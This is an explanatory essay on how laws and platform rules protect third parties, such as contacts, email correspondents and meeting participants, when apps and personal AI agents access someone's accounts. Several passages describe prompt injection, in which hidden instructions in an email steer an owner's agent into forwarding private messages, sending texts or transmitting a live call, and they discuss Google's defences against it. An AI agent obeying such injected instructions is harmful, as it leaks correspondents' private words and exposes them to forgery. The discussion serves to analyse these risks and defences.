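When a user turned on the contacts feature, WhatsApp received every number in the address book. It turned the numbers of non-users into "lossy" hashes, each of which could stand for several phone numbers, and stored the hashes with links to the users who had uploaded the numbers. If a non-user later joined, WhatsApp could quickly update the contact lists of people who had their number.

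The Irish regulator at first considered that a number stopped being personal data after this treatment. Other national regulators objected, and in July 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between them, ruled that the stored hashes, together with the linked users' numbers, were still personal data. The links can reveal which number a hash stands for. Suppose a hash could stand for 16 numbers, only five of them in service. If everyone who uploaded it lives in Cork, and only one of the five numbers belongs to someone there, that number can be singled out.

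The final decision treated WhatsApp as a controller of the non-users' numbers and found that it had not given non-users the information the law required. But the case was about transparency, so WhatsApp had to tell non-users what it did with their numbers but did not have to ask their permission. A notice on WhatsApp's website does little for someone who has no reason to visit it, and the fine did not compensate non-users.

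### Who sends an app's invitation

Recipients in the United States have had a more direct remedy, at least in theory. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people sue over certain automated calls and texts they did not agree to receive, for at least $500 per call or text. When an app texts its user's contacts, the recipient needs to know whether the user or the company behind the app is the sender.

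In a July 2015 order, the US Federal Communications Commission addressed who counts as the sender when an app texts a user's contacts. The Commission considers all the circumstances to decide who took the steps needed to physically place the call or text, and whether anyone else was so involved that the law should treat them as having initiated it. Glide, a video messaging app, sent invitations to everyone in the user's contacts unless the user opted out, so the Commission treated Glide as the sender. A user of another app, TextMe, had to tap a button to invite friends, choose which contacts to invite, and tap again to send. The Commission was concerned that TextMe wrote the text, but it treated the user as the sender because the user decided whether to send it, when and to whom.

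If an owner tells a personal agent to text Ben that dinner is at eight, the owner has chosen the recipient, timing and content, and is plainly the sender. If the owner instead asks the agent to "invite anyone who might like my exhibition" and then approves a list of names, the case resembles TextMe, even if the agent wrote the invitations.

A standing instruction is harder to classify. An owner who lets an agent answer new messages without asking first does not choose who receives each reply or when it is sent, and in that respect the agent's provider looks more like Glide. But Glide's invitations promoted Glide, whereas the agent's reply is meant to serve its owner, who deliberately chose to let it answer. A court could reasonably treat the owner as the sender of an ordinary reply and the provider as the sender of any promotion it adds.

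The test fits worst when an attacker steers the agent through prompt injection. The owner may have only connected an account, and the provider's software sent the text message, but the attacker decided what the software would do. Under the Commission's second question, the attacker could count as the initiator. That is fair, but it does little to help a recipient who cannot find the attacker. The recipient would then have to argue that the owner or the provider was also involved closely enough to count as an initiator.

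A later ruling in the LinkedIn case used similar reasoning. According to *LinkedIn Can’t Shake Publicity Rights Claims Based on Reminder Emails*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the court emphasised that LinkedIn had decided how many emails to send and whether to include the member's picture, and that the reminders were worded differently from the first invitation. The Berlin appeal court was stricter with companies. It treated the emails sent through Facebook's referral tool as Facebook's advertising because Facebook had provided the tool. Under that approach, even TextMe might have been responsible for the invitations its users chose to send.

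The US test has less force now than it had in 2015. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the US Supreme Court limited the part of the law on automatic dialling to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent texting its owner's contacts would not normally need one. In 2025, the Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the Commission's reading of the Act. The test still helps in thinking about who sent a message, but a recipient cannot count on the $500.

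### Apple's and Google's rules on contacts

Apple and Google control which apps most people can install on their phones, so their rules can matter more than a court order against one company. Apps have needed the user's permission to read contacts on iPhones since 2012, the year Path stopped its secret uploads, and on Android phones since 2015. For years users had to share all their contacts or none, but since iOS 18 in 2024 iPhone users can share only the contacts they select. In 2026 Google announced a similar contact picker for Android 17, which gives an app only the people and details the user selects.

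Unlike the scopes for a Gmail account, these pickers let a careful user share only the contacts who have agreed. But the phone does not notify the contacts a user selects, and the app cannot verify that the user asked them first.

Some of Apple's rules protect the people in a user's address book even when the user would allow more. Its App Store guidelines forbid developers to build a contact database from users' contact data, whether for their own use or for sale. An app may message a user's contacts only when the user explicitly initiates it, and only "on an individualized basis". It may not offer a "Select All" option or select everyone by default, and it must show the user how the message will look to the recipient and who will appear as the sender. LinkedIn's screen with 1,132 people already selected would break these rules today. Google Play bans apps that send messages on a user's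 behalf without letting the user confirm the content and recipients, and it prohibits publishing people's non-public contacts without authorisation.

In November 2025 Apple added a rule requiring apps to clearly disclose when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. The rule would cover an app that sends a user's contacts to an outside AI company, but the user gives the permission, even when the data belong to someone else.

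These rules mostly let the user decide, within limits set by Apple and Google. Contacts benefit from the limits but cannot enforce them, and have to rely on app reviewers to notice violations. WhatsApp's chat privacy controls are a rare exception, because they let people restrict what others can export from a shared conversation.

The phone rules also do not cover many personal agents. When an owner connects a Gmail account to ChatGPT, ChatGPT gets the contacts from Google's servers using an OAuth token, so the phone's contact picker never appears. An agent on a desktop computer may be able to read the address book as a file. A rule against "Select All" does not stop an owner from typing "email everyone I know" to an agent that already has permission to send.

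## Facebook's friend permissions and the Google Docs worm

In the 2010s, Facebook and Google both relied on permission screens, which let account holders allow or refuse an app's request for data. On Facebook, people who connected a personality survey to their accounts gave its makers data about tens of millions of friends. At Google, a worm got into people's accounts by requesting permission under a false name.

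### A survey that collected its takers' friends

Facebook's early interface for outside developers, Graph API version 1, let an app collect profile data from the people who installed it and from their friends. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips for the FTC, describes how Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used it in 2014 for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Survey panels paid Americans a few dollars to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts to Kogan's app. The app collected each person's Facebook ID, gender, birth date, city, friends list and public page "likes". It collected much the same details about the friends, plus their names.

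Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. The algorithm could score the friends, who had not taken the survey. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica matched the scores to US voter records to profile voters and target advertising.

Between 250,000 and 270,000 people authorised the app, which collected data about 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 per user. The project cost a little over $500,000, or about a cent per friend. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*. The app also collected data about people who had exchanged Facebook messages with a user, according to *Facebook could face legal claims from a million UK users* by Leigh Day, a law firm that was calling for compensation at the time. Those people were in much the same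 position as the correspondents of someone who connects an agent to a mailbox.

### What the friends could have known

Bird & Bird's *Facebook Cambridge Analytica monetary penalty* notes that the app asked people who installed it for permission to access information about their friends, including birth dates and cities. The friends saw no such request. Facebook had a setting that let users limit what other people's apps could collect about them, but it was separate from the setting for who could see a post, and most of the sharing was on by default. To find the setting, people first had to suspect that a friend's app could collect their information.

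When the story broke in March 2018, Facebook denied there had been a data breach, saying that people had chosen to sign up to Kogan's app and everyone involved had consented. For the friends, consent can only have meant accepting Facebook's terms and leaving a setting alone. Facebook could have made a better argument, that the friends had already let the installers see these details and people often repeat what friends tell them. But someone who lets a friend see their birthday has not agreed to let a political consultancy copy it, and no installer could have matched 200 friends to voter records by hand.

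The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum the law then allowed. In its statement, reproduced in PogoWasRight's *ICO issues maximum £500,000 fine to Facebook*, the ICO criticised Facebook for giving developers access to users' data between 2007 and 2014 without "sufficiently clear and informed consent". It also criticised Facebook for allowing access to the data of people who had not downloaded an app but were friends with someone who had. This second criticism would apply even if everyone who installed an app had fully understood the permissions they were granting. The ICO found that Facebook had processed data unfairly and secured it poorly, but it did not establish a rule that apps must ask every friend. The Drum's *Facebook issued £500k hit in Cambridge Analytica scandal* (2018) reported that Facebook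 "respectfully" disagreed with part of the decision. Facebook later paid the fine without admitting liability.

Only one of the FTC's three charges against Cambridge Analytica concerned the survey app, and it was about what installers were told. The other two concerned the company's false claims about its participation in the Privacy Shield, an EU-US framework for transferring personal data. About half of the survey takers had at first refused to connect their accounts, so the app began to display a promise that it would not download their name "or any other identifiable information". The FTC found this deceptive because the app collected Facebook IDs, which can be used to find a person's profile. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by then and did not contest the facts. As with Path, an accurate consent screen would have removed this charge but left the friends' data just as exposed. The details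 Phillips lists suggest that the app did not collect installers' names, as promised, but did collect their friends' names.

The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and anything developed from it. The order came after Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's parent company had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, and the FTC found that others still had copies. In a related case, Facebook paid a $5 billion civil penalty for deceiving users about their control over their information. None of that money went to the friends, though some could later claim a share of a $725 million class action settlement that Meta agreed to in 2022. It covered US Facebook users whether or not they had installed such an app.

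### The worm that asked for permission

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began to receive what looked like an invitation to a Google Docs file from someone they knew. Gizmodo reported that the link led to a genuine Google sign-in page and then to a request for access from an app called "Google Docs". The attacker had registered the app with Google under that name. Anyone who granted the request gave the attacker access to their contacts and Gmail account. The app then sent the same invitation to everyone in the contact list.

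The attacker didn't need anyone's password, because Google issued the app an OAuth token as soon as the victim approved it. Cloudmark, a security company, pointed out that the attack also worked on accounts with two-factor login. The second factor only checks the user's identity, and the victim really had logged in. Victims didn't have to open a malicious file either. Melissa and ILOVEYOU ran on the victim's computer, where antivirus software could in principle catch them, but this app ran elsewhere and used the victim's account through Google's servers. Anyone who checked whether the sign-in page belonged to Google would have found that it did.

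Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) reports that the company ended the campaign within an hour of detecting it. Google could act that fast because it had issued the tokens that gave the app access and could revoke them centrally. In the ILOVEYOU outbreak, someone had to clean each infected computer. Centralised access therefore helps correspondents in one way, provided the company that controls it notices the attack.

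Google said the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. Threatpost applied that percentage to Google's figure of one billion active Gmail users to get "up to 1 million", so this is an upper limit and the real number may be much lower. Google wrote of re-securing the "affected accounts", which suggests that its figure counts only people who gave the app access. If so, it leaves out people whose addresses the app took from a contact list and people who received the invitation but ignored it.

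In a statement quoted by Fordham University (2017), Google said that the campaign had accessed and used contact information but that "no other data was exposed", and that users didn't have to do anything further. The app had also obtained access to users' mail, but their correspondents' messages stayed private because the attacker apparently did not read them before Google cut off the access.

### How Facebook and Google tightened access

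In April 2014, Facebook announced that a new version of its interface would give developers data only about an app's own users. New apps had to follow the rule at once, while existing apps had another year. Kogan already had an app, which according to the FTC made him an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica. The surveys ran that summer, so the company collected the friends' data after Facebook had announced that it would end the practice.

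Removing Facebook's friend permissions was the most effective reform in either case, and it protected friends without requiring them to do anything. Google could not easily do the same for mail, because an app that reads an owner's inbox has to read what other people wrote, whereas a quiz works without the birthdays of its users' friends. Google instead kept the permission and put conditions on the developers who ask for it.

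After the worm, Google promised stricter policies for apps that use OAuth and closer monitoring of suspicious ones. By May 2022, its general policy for developers began by requiring them to "accurately represent" their identity and intent (Google, 2022). An app that requests a "sensitive" or "restricted" permission must now normally pass a review before the public can use it. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* requires the developer to prove ownership of its web domain, justify each permission and submit a video of the app using the permissions. An unknown developer's app called "Google Docs" should fail this review.

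An app that requests restricted permissions must also be of an approved type, such as a mail program, a backup tool or a productivity app with AI summaries. If it uses outside servers, an assessor approved by Google must carry out a security assessment at least every 12 months, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. But Nylas' *Google OAuth Verification* lists reading contacts and sending mail as only "sensitive", so an app that asks for just those two permissions needs no security assessment. A worm like the one in 2017 needs only those two.

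Google's Limited Use rules restrict what developers do with a user's data once they have it. Google's current Workspace policy forbids them to sell the data, use it for advertising or lending decisions, or train AI models on it, except a personalised model for that user. They may use the data only to provide or improve features that are prominent in the app. A developer's staff may read specific messages if the user explicitly agrees. Otherwise, they may read messages only for security, to comply with the law, or in anonymised and aggregated form.

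These rules protect a correspondent's words as much as the user's, because everything in the mailbox counts as the user's data. If Ben writes to Ana about a debt, the rules bar Ana's mail app from passing the message to a lender. The protection is weaker when the user agrees to an exception. Ana can let a support engineer open Ben's message to fix a fault, and the policy does not require anyone to ask Ben.

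### What the rules require of AI agents

The same policy applies to AI agents that connect to Gmail, including those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. Developers must ask users to confirm an agent's use of such tools, and must protect against prompt injection with Google's own filter, Model Armor, or another defence. In its security instructions for MCP, Google says developers who choose their own defence must document it "in order for users to accept that risk". Users can accept the risk to their own secrets this way, but a hidden instruction could also make the agent forward medical news from a friend who never accepted the risk.

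No filter removes that risk. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

Google went further in November 2026, when it added terms for AI agents and released the tools described in its *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026). From 1 February 2027, agents must reach Gmail through Google's own MCP servers, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026). *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026) describes Google's command-line tool as a second permitted route.

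The Gmail server that Google offers to everyone can search and read mail and write drafts, but it can't send, reply or forward. Google reserves those functions for partners and has not explained who qualifies, though Anthropic already advertises them for Claude. The Japanese site GameBusiness.jp (2026) reports that an agent needs a person's confirmation to send mail or change who can see a file.

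Withholding an agent's ability to send email probably protects correspondents more than another warning would, since the agent then can't mail them forged invoices or a worm. An owner could still send a manipulated draft without reading it closely. Smith also notes that the separate server for Google Chat can send messages, so colleagues who use Chat are less protected than people who use email.

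Under the new terms, developers may process the data only for "active, user-authorized tasks" and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on search indexes and profiles built from the data. OpenAI currently keeps existing chats and saved memories after an owner disconnects Gmail, so strict enforcement could prevent correspondents' information from being stored for years. The terms also limit the volume of requests, and Google (2026) gave mass copying as one reason. These limits may help against mass copying, but they don't prevent the leak of a single message.

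Google also has commercial reasons for these rules. The terms forbid using the data to build a competing product, and small developers lose functions that a large partner can keep. Business customers and developers have complained that the changes could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

### When the owner is also the developer

Many of these checks don't apply when owners run an agent themselves. Under OpenClaw's instructions for gog, a tool that gives agents access to Google accounts, owners create their own project and OAuth credentials in Google's developer console. They then click "Publish app", which does not submit anything to Google for review. Google does not require the review or the yearly security assessment for personal apps with fewer than 100 users, who can click through a warning that the app is unverified.

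ClawHub's *Gmail OAuth Setup*, a set of instructions for OpenClaw agents, tells owners how to get past the warning and says, "Safe to proceed since you own the app." Unlike users in 2017, the owner is not giving a stranger access to the mailbox, but the agent may still obey a hidden instruction in an email, and owning the credentials does not prevent that.

Google's data policy still covers unverified apps, but the owner is now both the developer, who must explain what the app does with the data, and the user, who must read the explanation and consent. As the developer, the owner must also protect against prompt injection, and without a review Google has little chance of finding out whether they have. gog's protections include a switch that blocks sending, a read-only mode and markers around text from outsiders. Its MCP server is read-only unless the owner allows more. Outside the MCP server,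 these protections are mostly optional, so a correspondent's safety depends on the owner finding them and turning them on.

The 2027 rule may not change much here. Smith thinks its wording plausibly covers even a personal script that sends an inbox to an AI model, but Google has not addressed hobby use directly. Agents that keep calling Gmail the old way will break the terms and face lower usage limits, but their requests will still work.

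### Notice, refusal and remedy for correspondents

Google requires developers to explain their data use inside the app, immediately before they ask for consent, but the user's correspondents never open the app and so don't see the explanation. If an intruder gets into a developer's systems, the developer must notify Google promptly and before making any public statement. Google's policy does not require the developer to tell the people whose messages the intruder may have read, although breach-notification laws sometimes do. If an attacker steals an agent's tokens, those people may need to know that the next message from a familiar address could be a forgery.

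Correspondents have almost no power to refuse an agent access to the messages they send. The clearest exception is that apps may send bulk commercial email only to people who have "consented to receive emails". Google also bans apps that monitor or distribute data from its video meetings "without legal authorization or without consent", but does not specify whose consent. Neither rule lets someone keep ordinary messages away from a friend's agent. A mail service could in principle let senders mark a message as closed to outside apps, and Google would have to honour the mark on its servers. Owners' agents would then miss part of a conversation, which is a real drawback, but correspondents would gain a choice that the present rules leave entirely to the owner.

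Google can cut off an app that breaks the policy, which prevents further harm but does not recover a leaked message or money paid on a forged invoice. The policy offers correspondents no complaints procedure or compensation. Developers must delete data when a user asks, but the policy does not give the same right to the person who wrote the message. When the agent is self-hosted, that person can only ask the owner, who may be the friend whose agent leaked the message.

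## Lawsuits by people on the other side: Gmail scanning and AI meeting notes

People usually cannot stop a recipient's agent from reading what they send, but they may be able to sue over it. In the United States, they have mostly relied on wiretap laws. These laws protect everyone in a conversation, so a person can sue a company without having had an account with it. People who wrote to Gmail users sued Google under these laws in the 2010s, and people whose meetings were recorded by AI notetakers are bringing similar suits now.

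### One-party and all-party consent

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting messages or conversations, which means obtaining their contents on the way from one person to another, for example by tapping a call or copying an email before it arrives. But under the one-party consent rule, anyone taking part in a conversation may intercept it, or let someone else do so, without asking the others (WilmerHale, *2025 Year in Review*, 2026).

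California, Florida and Pennsylvania are among the states that require all-party consent to record a conversation. Suppose Ana and Ben both live in Los Angeles, and Ana lets an AI notetaker record their video call. Ana's permission is normally enough under federal law, but California law also requires Ben's.

Most of the lawsuits rely on two sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. Section 631 prohibits wiretapping, including attempts to learn the contents of a message in transit. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation unless everyone consents. Victims can claim a fixed sum without proving a financial loss, which helps because few people could put a dollar amount on the harm of a stranger hearing their conversation.

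### Gmail and the people who wrote to its users

In lawsuits beginning in 2010, plaintiffs accused Google of scanning emails to choose advertisements and build user profiles. Some plaintiffs had no Gmail account and had never agreed to Google's terms, but had exchanged email with Gmail users. Lucy Koh, the federal judge who later decided the LinkedIn case, ruled on Google's request to dismiss the claims in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013). At that stage, a judge assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether that conduct would be illegal.

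Google argued that people who write to a Gmail user consent to Google's scanning, because everyone who uses email understands and accepts that computers process it automatically. The argument has some merit, since email cannot arrive unless servers handle it, and most people know about spam filters. But Koh found that the precedents Google cited covered only consent to the recipient's use of a message. In one, the court held that a suspect who messaged an undercover police officer had consented to the officer keeping the messages. None of the precedents let a company between the sender and the recipient use a message for its own purposes. Koh reasoned that if merely writing to someone amounted to consent, the rule against interception would prohibit very little.

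Koh reasoned that implied consent requires adequate notice that the interception is happening. Knowing that a company could monitor a message is not enough, and people can consent to one use of their messages without consenting to others. Google told Gmail users, in a passage of its terms about objectionable material, that it might screen content. Koh held that this did not cover scanning to target advertisements or build profiles, so even Gmail users had not clearly consented.

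The non-users' federal claims survived partly because of this defect in Google's terms, which the non-users had never seen. Federal law requires only one party's consent, so a clear agreement between Google and the Gmail user at the other end could have defeated those claims. Only the claims under state laws that require every party's consent would then have remained.

Google also relied on an exemption for equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. Balasubramani (2013) noted in *Wiretap Claims Against Gmail Scanning Survive Motion to Dismiss* that Koh read "ordinary" as a limit. The exemption might cover spam filtering, which helps Google deliver email, but not the scanning the plaintiffs described. Google did win on section 632. According to The Verge Today's *Google loses motion to dismiss gmail keyword scanning complaints*, Koh reasoned that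 email is less confidential than a phone call because the recipient's computer keeps a copy that the recipient can easily pass on.

### Why the non-users could not sue together

Few people would pay a lawyer to sue individually over scanned email, so the plaintiffs asked Koh to certify a class, which would have let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. According to *Privacy Class Action Against Google Denied* (O'Loughlin, 2014), the case concerned hundreds of millions of email users. Koh refused to certify the class in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2014) because whether people had consented depended on what each of them had known.

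Google could point to many places where people might have learned about the scanning, including help pages, blog posts and a filing for investors. One page described a user who sees an ad from a local camera shop after receiving many messages about cameras. Someone who read that page before writing to a Gmail user may have consented, but someone who had never heard of the scanning had not. Koh called implied consent an "intensely factual question", according to ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn’t Coincidental, Grandma*, and thought individual questions would outweigh the common ones.

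ZwillGen's *Court Denies Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2014) called the 2013 ruling a "double edged sword". Koh had refused to assume that all non-users consented, and for the same reason she could not assume that none had. A Massachusetts court also refused to certify a Gmail class in the *Marquis Class Certification Opinion*.

As a practice becomes better known, a company can more easily argue that anyone who still writes to its users accepts it. This is hard on correspondents, who may have no way to refuse except to stop writing to a relative or a client. Providers of personal agents could make the same argument if the agents become common.

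Koh again declined to dismiss similar claims on their merits in a new lawsuit, *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016). The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling on whether Google could scan non-users' messages for advertising.

### Brewer v. Otter.ai

Otter's Notetaker joins online meetings as a separate participant, then records and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, discovered that it had recorded a confidential conversation, and filed *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025) on 15 August. LAist reported that, according to the lawsuit, Otter did not by default ask people in a meeting for permission to record, or tell them that it used the recordings to improve its AI. Notetaker might ask the host for permission, but only if the host had no Otter account, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*.

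Otter's privacy policy makes its customers responsible for getting consent from co-workers, friends and other third parties, as ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out. WhatsApp's terms did much the same with the phone numbers in its users' address books. This makes some sense, because the customer knows who will be in the meeting and can speak to them. But Otter receives the recording whether or not the customer has asked anyone, and it allegedly profits from training on that recording. Otter could also have designed Notetaker to ask everyone for consent.

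A judge combined Brewer's case with similar ones in October 2025. Otter argued that it merely provided a service at the account holder's direction, and that the plaintiffs had not shown any injury. Judge Eumi K. Lee rejected both arguments in August 2026, at least for this early stage of the case. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Lee relied on the allegation that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. If that allegation is true, Otter could be a third-party eavesdropper even though the account holder had invited it.

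The main claims under federal and California wiretap law can therefore continue, as can claims under an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them. No court has yet found that Otter broke the law.

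Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) reports that Lee also required plaintiffs who said a conversation was confidential to describe its substance, not just call it "private" or "sensitive". Someone who sues because a company overheard a private conversation may therefore have to reveal some of it in a court filing.

### The exception to one-party consent

According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the plaintiffs in the Otter case say that only the account holder agreed to the recording. Under the federal rule, one person's consent is normally enough. But the plaintiffs are relying on an exception for interceptions whose purpose is to commit a crime or a tort, which is a wrong that people can sue over.

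The plaintiffs in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a lawsuit filed in July 2026 against another maker of AI meeting notes, argue that Granola's violations of California privacy law defeat its customer's consent (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). Courts have generally required a further wrong besides the interception, because if recording without all-party consent were enough, one-party consent would offer little protection whenever California law applied. Secretly training an AI model on the recording might qualify, but a company could reply that its purpose was to improve a product.

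WilmerHale says the results depend on the court and on how plaintiffs present the facts. Judge Susan Illston applied the crime-tort exception in two cases against advertising companies that tracked people across websites, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception*. In March 2026, a federal court in Washington state dismissed a claim about health information collected on a medical website. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim* (2026) reports that the court held the exception applies only when a party intercepts communications specifically to commit a separate wrong.

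### Tool or listener

Section 631 claims often depend on whether a judge treats an AI notetaker as Ana's tool, like a tape recorder on her desk, or as a separate listener, like a friend she allows to listen on another phone. The notetaker resembles the recorder because it works for Ana, but it also sends Ben's words to a company that may have its own reasons for wanting them.

Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether the provider is Ana's tool or a separate listener. Under the "extension" test, it is her tool if it handles the conversation only for her. Under the "capability" test, it is a separate listener if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it has not done so.

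Illston chose the capability test in August 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and an AI assistant from the company ConverseNow handled the call. Taylor did not realise the call was connected to anyone but Domino's, according to the National Law Review. The personal and financial details she gave were enough to make the conversation plausibly confidential.

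In November 2025 another court used the same test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analysed callers' words and moods. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the plaintiff alleged that Invoca could use the data for itself and did so. That case, like Otter's, would probably have survived under either test. The choice of test matters more for a provider that could train on conversations but has promised not to.

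The wording of section 631 favours the capability test. The section prohibits trying to learn a message's contents and separately prohibits using them, so not using the contents should not excuse a provider that tried to learn them. The test also suits people like Ben, who cannot see Ana's contract with the provider or check whether the provider keeps to it. But almost any online service that handles conversations could use them, so ordinary voicemail might count as wiretapping under the test. The test also gives companies less reason to promise not to use conversations, because a promise alone may not protect them. A technical barrier that stops the provider from reading the conversation would protect the provider under both tests, though an AI model on the provider's servers normally has to process the words in readable form.

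Providers' own privacy policies can count against them. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a customer who phoned a Chipotle restaurant reached SoundHound's voice agent. According to Bleicher and Landis, the customer's lawyers cite SoundHound's statements that it uses conversations to improve its services as evidence that SoundHound was not merely the restaurant's tool. The customer heard that the call "will be recorded", but argues that this gave no notice that an outside AI company was using it.

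Providers have a better defence under federal law if they carry the calls themselves. In January 2026 an Illinois federal court dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a patient objected to AI tools that analysed calls to a dental company. JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* reports that the court held that RingCentral, the phone provider, was acting in the ordinary course of its business. According to LawSnap's *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?*, the court regarded any improvement to the AI as "incidental" to the service. The court read the ordinary-course exemption more broadly than Koh had in the Gmail case. The patient filed an amended complaint in February, arguing that the AI tools were optional extras and that training models was a separate business purpose.

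### An agent that reads stored mail

Suppose Ben emails Ana, and an hour later Ana's agent searches the mailbox and sends Ben's message to its provider. Ben probably has no wiretap claim, even in California. The federal Wiretap Act protects messages in transit, and Ben's had already arrived. The part of section 631 about learning a message's contents has the same limit. Section 632 does not depend on transit, but Koh's reasoning about email would make it hard for Ben to argue that the message was confidential.

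A different federal law restricts access to stored messages but lets users of a service authorise access to messages meant for them. Koh dismissed the LinkedIn members' claim under that law because they had pressed "Allow", and Ana's approval of the agent would probably have the same effect. The tool-or-listener test may never come up, because Ana's provider could train a model on Ben's message without intercepting anything, though it might break its own promises or Google's rules. European data protection law also covers stored messages, so it doesn't have this gap.

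When an agent starts work as soon as new mail arrives, the distinction can depend on a few seconds. Copying a message just before delivery could be interception, while copying it just after probably is not, although Ben loses the same privacy either way. Timing also separates an outside provider from the mail company, because an agent that connects through an OAuth token reads what is already in the mailbox, whereas Google can process a message before delivering it, as it allegedly did in the Gmail case.

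Google's AI model, Gemini, can now read mail in Gmail. In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs objected that Google had switched on its Gemini features by default. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because they had not shown that Gemini read any particular personal information or how it harmed them. Inside Class Actions reports that showing what an AI tool could do was not enough. The ruling is consistent with the capability test, which decides who counts as a listener, not whether anyone was injured. But the ruling leaves plaintiffs with a practical problem, because people rarely know what an AI system has read.

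The judge also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could switch the features off. That reasoning would not apply to someone who writes to a Gmail user, because they can't change the user's settings. But the proposed class consisted of Google account holders, according to the National Law Review, so the case did not test a correspondent's claim. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

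### An agent that listens live

If Ana's agent transcribes a call with Ben as they speak, it captures the conversation in transit, which strengthens Ben's legal position. Under federal law, Ana's consent still normally protects her and the provider unless the crime-or-tort exception applies. In California, Ben's consent matters too, and he may have a claim against the provider under section 631 if the provider is a separate listener.

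The recording may be illegal even if the provider is only a tool. Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, even when a participant makes the recording. A provider that successfully argues that it was Ana's tool may therefore leave Ana responsible. For owners who accept terms like Otter's, the clause about getting consent may describe a legal duty they already have. Running the agent entirely on Ana's computer would remove the outside listener, but Ana would still need Ben's consent to keep a recording of a confidential call.

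A court may well find implied consent if the agent announces itself, explains who will receive the conversation and why, and Ben stays on the call. Ben can then choose whether to stay, although an employee in a meeting with a manager may not feel free to leave. Granola's customers can turn on a chat message or a video watermark to notify participants, but Bleicher and Landis note that these are optional and that the lawsuit accuses Granola of advertising its invisibility. Participants without accounts also cannot opt out of Granola's use of anonymised meeting data to improve its models. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) adds that, according to Granola, nobody can extract data from a model after training.

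People who consent to a recording may also not have consented to everyone who later receives it. An engineering company dismissed Lindsay Waninger in an online meeting in February 2025, and the AI notetaker Fireflies kept transcribing after Waninger left. It then sent Waninger the whole transcript, in which a colleague hoped the replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". Clifford Chance reports that Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The colleagues had reason to regret the disclosure, but it gave Waninger evidence of possible discrimination that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

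Wiretap law is much less useful when an agent makes a mistake or is attacked. It prohibits intentional interception, so it probably does not cover an agent accidentally emailing an old transcript to the wrong person. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make Ana's agent transmit a live call, the attacker has intercepted it without anyone's consent, and Ben could sue if the attacker can be found. Suing Ana or the provider over the attack would be harder, since neither intended the attacker to hear the call. If the attacker only steals Ben's old emails or sends him a forged invoice, there may be no interception.

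## Payees in another person's bank data: how European law treats access granted by someone else

European data protection law covers stored information, so it can protect the writer of an old email where American wiretap law probably can't. EU regulators worked out much of their approach to people whose data appears in someone else's account in the narrower context of banking apps. An app that reads Ana's bank account to help her budget also reads data about Ben if he has ever split a bill with her or sold her a bicycle.

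### Silent parties in open banking

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, a bank must let a licensed company read a customer's payment account if the customer asks. This arrangement, usually called open banking, resembles an agent's access to a mailbox because one person lets a company or agent see an account full of other people's details. Member states had until January 2018 to adopt the rules.

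In *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) uses the term "silent parties" for other people whose data appear in an account that a customer has let a service access. The EDPB's example is someone who has paid money into the customer's account, but the definition also covers anyone the customer pays.

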